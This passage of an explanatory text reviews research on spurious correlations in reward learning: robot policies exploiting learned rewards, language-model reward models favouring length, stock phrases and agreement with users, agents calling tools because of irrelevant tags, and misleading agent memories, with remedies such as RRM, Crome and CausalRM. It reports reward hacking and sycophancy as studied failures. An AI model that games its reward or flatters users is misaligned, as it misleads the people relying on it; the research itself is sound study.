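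Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%.

Suppose people compare pairs of answers and always choose the correct one. The reward model identifies the correct answer in 90% of pairs. The correct answer is 100 words longer in 80% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest, and these rates are the same whether or not the model identifies it. The reward function that best fits these choices gives ln 9 = 2.20 points for looking correct and ln 4 = 1.39 points for every 100 words, although nobody chose an answer for its length. As with the imperfect pedestrian detector, the fit uses length to make up for errors in identifying the correct answer.

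Length never decides a comparison in this dataset, because the 1.39 points for length are fewer than the 2.20 for looking correct. The reward model therefore ranks 90% of held-out pairs correctly, just as it would without the credit for length. But an answer that looks wrong scores 0.58 points more than one that looks correct if it is 200 words longer, so the formula gives it a 64% chance of being preferred.

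### Robots that earn the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues studied this failure with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They recorded an expert policy while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of recordings and always labelled the one with more true reward as preferred. This gave 780 comparisons from 40 recordings, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324.

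The reward model's input included irrelevant features, such as joint speeds in Reacher. Tien and colleagues trained one policy on the learned reward for a million steps and another on the true reward. The table gives percentages for the largest dataset, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Held-out comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
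|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the second policy was better. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the problem was in the reward model.

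The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Speed had correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, and a spinning arm moves much faster than most of the recorded arms did. In most Feeding recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted the reward about as well as the distance between them. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

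Removing the irrelevant features improved results in Reacher almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misused feature was a real cause of the reward. More comparisons raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but the rate stayed at or below 10% in the other two tasks. The 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 recordings, so they were much less varied than one might expect from their number.

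A larger network helped consistently only in Feeding with the most data. Tien and colleagues also used the EPIC distance to measure how far the learned reward was from the true one. The larger network's reward was slightly closer than the smaller network's on the recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.707 against 0.598).

Errors in the comparisons had a similar effect. When the program sometimes chose the worse recording, as a person might, the reward models stayed accurate on held-out comparisons but the policies got much worse. In one such experiment, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

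Tien and colleagues also varied how they generated the comparisons. In Reacher, recordings from successive stages of an agent's training worked no better than those from the noisy expert. In an experiment they call preliminary, they then added comparisons during training, in 50 rounds with ten new recordings of the latest policy each time. The policies remained poor, which is unexpected because DAgger corrects the brake-light rule by labelling the situations the learner itself encounters.

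The largest drop occurred in another Feeding experiment. Hiding the food from the reward model lowered the success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so seeing it was necessary for judging the task but not for performing it.

### Why optimisation creates its own distribution shift

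A cloned policy gets into unfamiliar situations by making mistakes, whereas a policy trained on a reward model gets into them because training favours whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour whose score is too high. The more training raises the score, the less useful the reward model's training comparisons are for checking whether the score is right.

Developers of language models try to limit this by penalising the policy for moving away from the model it started as, called the reference policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

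π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. In the example above, with β = 1, an extra 100 words makes an answer four times as likely relative to others. With β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. A mild correlation in the comparisons can therefore lead to answers far longer than any that people compared.

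Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on their robots. They trained a network to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and reduced the reward by the network's estimate of how much the two differed. The policies got worse, apparently because they could also score well by exploiting the network's errors.

### Length, format and agreement in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model on people's comparisons, uses the same kind of reward model. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of 700,000 comparisons. When they used a reward model trained on these comparisons to choose the best of eight answers, the chosen answers averaged 3,072 characters, compared with 1,770 for their corrected reward model.

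The direction of length bias depends on the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reward models for mathematics gave lower scores to longer solutions.

To test for a bias towards format, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added it at random to new answers and used each reward model to select the best one. The ordinary reward model favoured answers with the phrase, while the corrected one was much less sensitive to it.

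Agreement with the user, often called sycophancy, starts with the people who compare the answers. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human preference data tend to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the reward model learns this association and policy training then amplifies it. If the raters do prefer flattery, though, the reward model has predicted their choices correctly, and the mistake is treating those choices as a measure of quality.

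### Penalising a named attribute

The simplest remedy is to identify the misleading attribute and remove its influence. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and penalises correlation between the quality score and length. A more general penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Engineers can group answers by length, or by whether they agree with the user, and penalise the model for treating the groups differently.

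Requiring scores to be completely independent of length can be too strict. In the example above, the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the longer answers average 0.8 and the shorter ones 0.2, even with a perfect judge. Forcing these averages to be equal would take credit away from correct answers. The aim is that padding an answer doesn't change its score, which is a condition on the effect of an intervention rather than on a correlation.

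### Pairing answers with the wrong question

RRM, which stands for robust reward model, approximates such interventions without naming any attribute. Liu and colleagues assume that real quality depends on the prompt, whereas artefacts such as length and bold type belong to the answers alone. They create new training pairs as follows:

1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and draw two other prompts at random with theirs.
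2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each of the four answers from elsewhere, and label its own answer the better one. This gives eight pairs.
3. Pair the four answers from elsewhere with each other, and label each of these six pairs a tie.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs, keep those where its prediction is clearly off, and train a new model on these and the original data.

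A short answer to the right question now ranks above a long answer to the wrong one, and a longer answer gets no advantage when both are off topic.

Liu and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known rankings. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They also trained language models on answers ranked by each reward model. On AlpacaEval-2, which compares answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN reached 48.3% but did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench.

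Liu and colleagues claim to prove that these pairs remove the influence of artefacts on the predicted preference. However, a reward model could fit all the new pairs by checking relevance first and still favour the longer answer whenever both are relevant. Answers were shorter in their experiments, so training didn't produce this rule in full, but the new pairs don't prevent it. The ties also contributed little, since the AlpacaEval-2 win rate was 51.7% without them.

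### Changing one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs in which both answers address the question. Their method, Crome, works like this:

1. Ask a large language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. Have it rewrite an answer so that one of these attributes gets better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. Label the better version as preferred.
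3. Pair answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, as in RRM.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

For a tie, the training loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). This loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, for reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from the language model Gemma-2-9B.

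| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Here RRM lowered accuracy on safety and raised it on reasoning, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had found with different training data. Crome's advantage over RRM shrank to about one percentage point with another base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, the Gemma-based Crome model did better than both other models on 21 of 23 types of change. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of 32 answers. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated Crome's selection better than the ordinary model's in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%.

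The rewrites are imperfect interventions because making an answer clearer or more accurate often changes its length too, and training on the pair then rewards both changes. Srivastava and colleagues intend the ties to cancel this side effect. Under their theorem, the data needed grow only slowly with the number of misleading attributes, but the theorem assumes ideal rewrites and that changing a relevant attribute never changes a misleading one.

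### Letting the network separate the attributes

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no list of attributes. It splits the network's representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. Training uses an adversary, as task scrubbing does, to remove from the non-causal part any information that helps to predict people's preferences. The network must also be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.

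Yang and colleagues trained language models on the resulting scores. These models correctly answered an average of 74.0% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH, compared with 67.8% for models trained with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for those trained with the best alternative. In a version of the added-phrase test, CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points and the ordinary reward model's by 11.4. They present this as a test of sycophancy, but adding a fixed opening phrase is not the same as agreeing with the user.

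It is unclear why the method works. A misleading attribute such as length predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversary should remove it from the non-causal part, and nothing in the objective keeps it out of the causal part. The benefit may come from the limit Yang and colleagues place on how much information the causal part can hold. That limit isn't enough by itself. InfoRM, an earlier method based on it, led to only 48.0% correct answers, although its accuracy on held-out comparisons had been just 1.8 points below the ordinary model's.

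### When one bias replaces another

Removing credit for one attribute can strengthen the influence of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a reward model's scores, subtracting up to eight points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The table shows average results over four runs without the penalty and with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
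|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so an engineer who tested only length and multiple choice would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressing doubt takes words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Brevity may also account for some of the lost accuracy, and this experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of overconfidence.

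Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect the problem. They hold the reward model, correction and test answers constant and construct four reference policies that lead to different outcomes, from a clean success to a loss of quality. Every test score is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. The result applies to RewardBench and to newer benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They recommend training with the corrected reward model or using it to select answers, starting from at least two different language models, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

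### What the engineer has to know beforehand

A penalty protects only against attributes that someone has named. Crome instead needs a list of what makes an answer good. A language model writes this list, and it may omit something or include an attribute that merely correlates with quality. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker language model to write the list and the new answers, Crome still averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, but this result doesn't show that either list was complete.

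RRM replaces the list with a rule that any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt is irrelevant. Agreement with the user does depend on the prompt, which contains the user's opinion, so the rule doesn't exclude it. Flattering and accurate answers both become less appealing when paired with a different question, so RRM's new pairs can't teach a reward model to tell them apart.

Some attributes, such as length, don't belong on either list, because extra length helps only when it adds something like a missing step, not when it repeats one. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone can't fully determine which attributes are causes. Even a correct list would not have prevented the failure in Feeding. The spoon's position was a cause, but the recordings contained too few examples of the spoon behind the head to show how the reward depended on it.

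## Language-model agents that call a tool because of a tag

Even a correct reward can leave some of an agent's decisions unchecked. Language-model agents often choose when to call tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter. Developers commonly train these choices by reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. This reward does not penalise a needless search if the answer is correct.

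Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether a language-model agent can learn to call a tool because of an irrelevant tag in the question. They trained the seven-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 500 mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset. Web search helps with the factual questions, and Python suits the mathematics. In each training run, they added one tag to every question of one kind and to no questions of the other kind.

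Three tags suggested search: an invented web index entry given as the question's source, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that answer from retrieved documents. Three others suggested programming: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets. None of the tags affects whether a question needs a tool.

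The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each question, here eight, and training makes the answers that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

All eight answers respond to the same question with the same tag. If the answers that used search are right more often, training makes searching more likely for that combination, but the reward doesn't determine whether the network should respond to the question or to the tag. The mathematics problems never carried a search-like tag, so they couldn't correct the mistake of searching because of the tag.

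### The same question with and without the tag

The measure of the fault is the tool-call rate with the tag minus the rate without it, on the same question:

Δ = π(tool | question, tag) − π(tool | question).

Here π is the share of attempts in which the agent calls the tool. The experimenter adds the tag, so the difference measures the effect of an intervention. The combination of a mathematics problem and a search-like tag never occurred in training, as in the crossed tests on robots.

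The table gives percentages for the three search-like tags on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K. Each entry shows the rate without the tag, then the rate with it.

| Tag | Test | Searches | Difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 2.7 → 22.6 | +19.9 | 54.0 → 53.4 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.9 → 40.1 | +39.2 | 84.4 → 83.0 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7 → 23.4 | +21.7 | 57.4 → 48.8 |
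| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0 → 9.5 | +9.5 | 93.4 → 81.6 |
| Reference | DeepMath | 1.8 → 9.5 | +7.7 | 57.8 → 56.4 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 1.2 → 21.3 | +20.1 | 89.2 → 86.4 |

When the model had trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag in the test raised searches by at most 1.8 points.

An engineer who checked only the final answers could easily miss the fault. The web index tag raised needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The answer-format tag lowered GSM8K accuracy by 11.8 points, but it raised searches by only 9.5 points, so something besides the searches probably contributed to the drop.

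Yang and colleagues also varied the share of training questions with the answer-format tag that were factual. At 80%, the tag still raised searches by 11.7 points on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K. At 70%, it had no effect. This threshold is based on one tag and one training run at each level.

Even so, the shortcut persisted through far more counterexamples here than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. This may be because a CoinRun agent loses reward when it misses the coin, whereas a needless search usually doesn't reduce reward.

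### Whether the agent must first learn the tool

The code-like tags accompanied the mathematics problems in training, and the experiment tested whether they would trigger Python on factual questions. On Natural Questions, they changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3, +0.7 and +5.2 points. The script line produced the 5.2-point increase, but it also produced a 4.1-point increase in a model trained without it.

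Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agent had learned. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that the shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well, and that more capable agents may therefore be more vulnerable.

The search-like tags might also have worked better because of their meaning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, putting code-like ones on factual questions and search-like ones on mathematics. Each row of the table gives the range of differences, in percentage points, across three tags and two tests. The factual tests were Natural Questions and 2Wiki.

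| Tags | Tagged questions | Needless calls measured | Trained with tag | Trained without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-like | Factual | Search on mathematics | +7.7 to +39.2 | −0.3 to +1.8 |
| Code-like | Factual | Search on mathematics | 0.0 to +3.5 | −2.2 to −0.1 |
| Code-like | Mathematics | Python on factual questions | −0.3 to +5.2 | −0.7 to +5.3 |
| Search-like | Mathematics | Python on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 | −3.0 to +3.2 |

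The code-like tags on factual questions show that a tag's meaning matters, since they barely affected the agent even though it had learned to search. The search-like tags on mathematics are less informative, because the agent had learned the tool poorly and the tag also didn't fit the tool.

The claim about learning therefore rests on comparing search with Python, which differ in other ways too. Before training, the model already solved about 58% of the DeepMath problems and 90% of those in GSM8K, almost without searching. If it could often solve them without Python too, calling Python added little reward, so training would have only weakly reinforced the call and its link with a tag. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model used Python on mathematics. They tested one base model and one well-learned tool, with one run per condition, so their explanation is plausible but not established.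 A stronger test would train the same model until Python clearly improved its answers, then repeat the experiment with the code-like tags.

### A penalty for needless calls

Their remedy adds a penalty for each unnecessary tool call:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A correct answer after two needless searches scores zero, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, receives the question, the name of the tool and what the agent entered, and judges whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool.

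With the penalty, none of the search-like tags raised searches on mathematics by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems rose from 82–86% to about 92%. Yang and colleagues say that accuracy stayed the same or improved relative to training without a tag, but on DeepMath problems with the web index tag it was 55.2% with the penalty and 59.0% after training without a tag.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the paper reports the penalty's results only on mathematics, where the best policy is never to search. An agent that had stopped searching on every kind of question would show the same low search rates there. The penalty could cause this, because a large model may have memorised a fact that a smaller one has to look up. Ruling it out would require the search rate and accuracy on factual questions.

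The judge adds causal information missing from the correct-answer reward, namely that solving a mathematics problem doesn't require a web search. Nobody has to list the misleading tags, but the judge must correctly identify which tools a task needs. It may also be biased, as reward models are.

### Misleading correlations in stored memories

An agent can act on a spurious correlation without any further training. Many agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve similar ones as guidance, while the language model itself stays unchanged. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes three ways in which these records can mislead:

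- **A recorded common cause.** In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents asked to cool something go to the fridge early and tend to succeed. Going to the fridge first has a correlation of 0.62 with success, which falls to 0.03 when the comparison takes the type of task into account.
- **An unrecorded common cause.** Well-tuned agents may both explore a room in a spiral and succeed more often. If the memory doesn't record how good each agent was, the spiral looks like the reason for success.
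- **Selection through a collider.** An online shop may rank products highly because they meet the customer's requirements or because they are cheap. An agent that remembers only top-ranked products then sees a link between price and suitability that doesn't exist in the full catalogue.

To see how selection creates such a link, suppose half of all bags are suitable and half are cheap, independently of each other, and a bag reaches the top results if it is either. All the expensive bags in the top results are then suitable, but only half of the cheap ones are. The paper's example goes the other way. The question is whether a cheap, top-ranked product meets the requirements, and "yes" counts as the misled answer, although this kind of selection would normally make a cheap product look less suitable than an expensive one.

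The benchmark contains 21,972 pairs of spuriously linked variables from ALFWorld, simulated science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The researchers found them using the PC algorithm, which had failed on MountainCar, but added known facts such as which actions change which objects. They then tested whether each link disappeared when they held its supposed cause fixed. Nearly half of the pairs come from only 81 recorded shopping sessions, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

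The table gives results, in per cent, for the language model Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning followed each misleading pattern. Arrows show the change after adding the paper's remedy, CAMEL.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 → 83.9 | 39.5 → 20.5 | 61.8 → 42.5 | 33.2 → 14.8 |
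| Mem0 | 63.7 → 71.3 | 44.8 → 25.8 | 68.3 → 49.0 | 37.6 → 19.2 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 → 76.5 | 48.3 → 29.3 | 73.7 → 54.4 | 41.5 → 23.1 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 → 93.8 | 52.7 → 33.7 | 77.4 → 58.1 | 45.8 → 27.4 |

Memory improved accuracy on ordinary tasks but made the agents much more likely to follow misleading patterns. The researchers had inserted these patterns into the stored records, which agents without memory never saw. The comparison therefore shows that agents follow misleading records when they have them, but it does not measure how often such records arise in normal use.

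### How CAMEL alters the memory

Memory systems commonly represent each record as a list of numbers, h, and retrieve records whose numbers resemble those of the current request. CAMEL changes this in three places:

1. Before storing a record, it subtracts the average μ of the records already written in the same step of the task, and stores h − μ. This should remove what the records share only because of their setting.
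2. It stores every record that isn't a duplicate, whether or not the task succeeded, so that success doesn't determine what enters the memory.
3. After retrieval, it looks for directions in which records differ more between steps than within them. It moves records that depend strongly on these directions down the list.

The method treats shared context as misleading, although some of it is useful. For example, an agent asked to cool a tomato should find records of other cooling tasks. The first operation also leaves the first record in each step unchanged, because the average starts at zero.

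A more serious problem is that the published improvements are mostly identical. With Qwen3.6-27B, CAMEL raises accuracy by exactly 7.6 percentage points and lowers the three other rates by exactly 19.0, 19.3 and 18.4 for all four memory systems on all four datasets. Most of the results with a Llama model show the same differences. Average improvements from sixteen separate experiments would hardly agree to one decimal place, especially when the results without CAMEL varied by several points between runs. *The Trap of Trajectory* doesn't explain the pattern, so its tables can't establish how well CAMEL works, and the benchmark's other figures are less credible too.

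### Other evidence from agents with memory

A simpler experiment gives independent evidence that stored examples can mislead a model. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model sets of six film reviews as its memory, with a bracketed exclamation mark on every positive review. They then put the mark on negative reviews, or removed it from positive ones, to test whether the model would follow the mark instead of the text.

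The model was often as confident in its misled answers as in its correct ones. Tran and colleagues instead measured how its internal state changed when they altered the review. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure distinguished misled from sound cases with a score of 0.92 when they moved the mark to negative reviews and 0.97 when they removed it. Confidence scored 0.50 and 0.68. They conclude that answers alone can't identify the fault, but a tester who knows the correct answers can still find it by altering the mark. Their method is more useful when those answers aren't available, though it requires access to the model's internal state. In a further test on mathematics problems, retrieving more examples with the same misleading association made the model follow it more often.

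Errors in an agent's memory can also affect later tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks after the researchers added errors to its initial memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can persist after the record that introduced it is deleted. An agent follows a faulty rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from the new record.

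The Anti-Persistence method keeps records of actions and outcomes but discards any advice derived from them after each task. It achieved the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of language model and benchmark. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, it succeeded in 54.7% of tasks, compared with 42.7% for an agent that stored only derived rules and summaries, and 33.3% for one that also stored the original records.

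Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this feedback loop, but they don't claim to have proved that the loop caused the lower success rates. Discarding the advice doesn't fully break the loop, because the actions it led to remain in memory.
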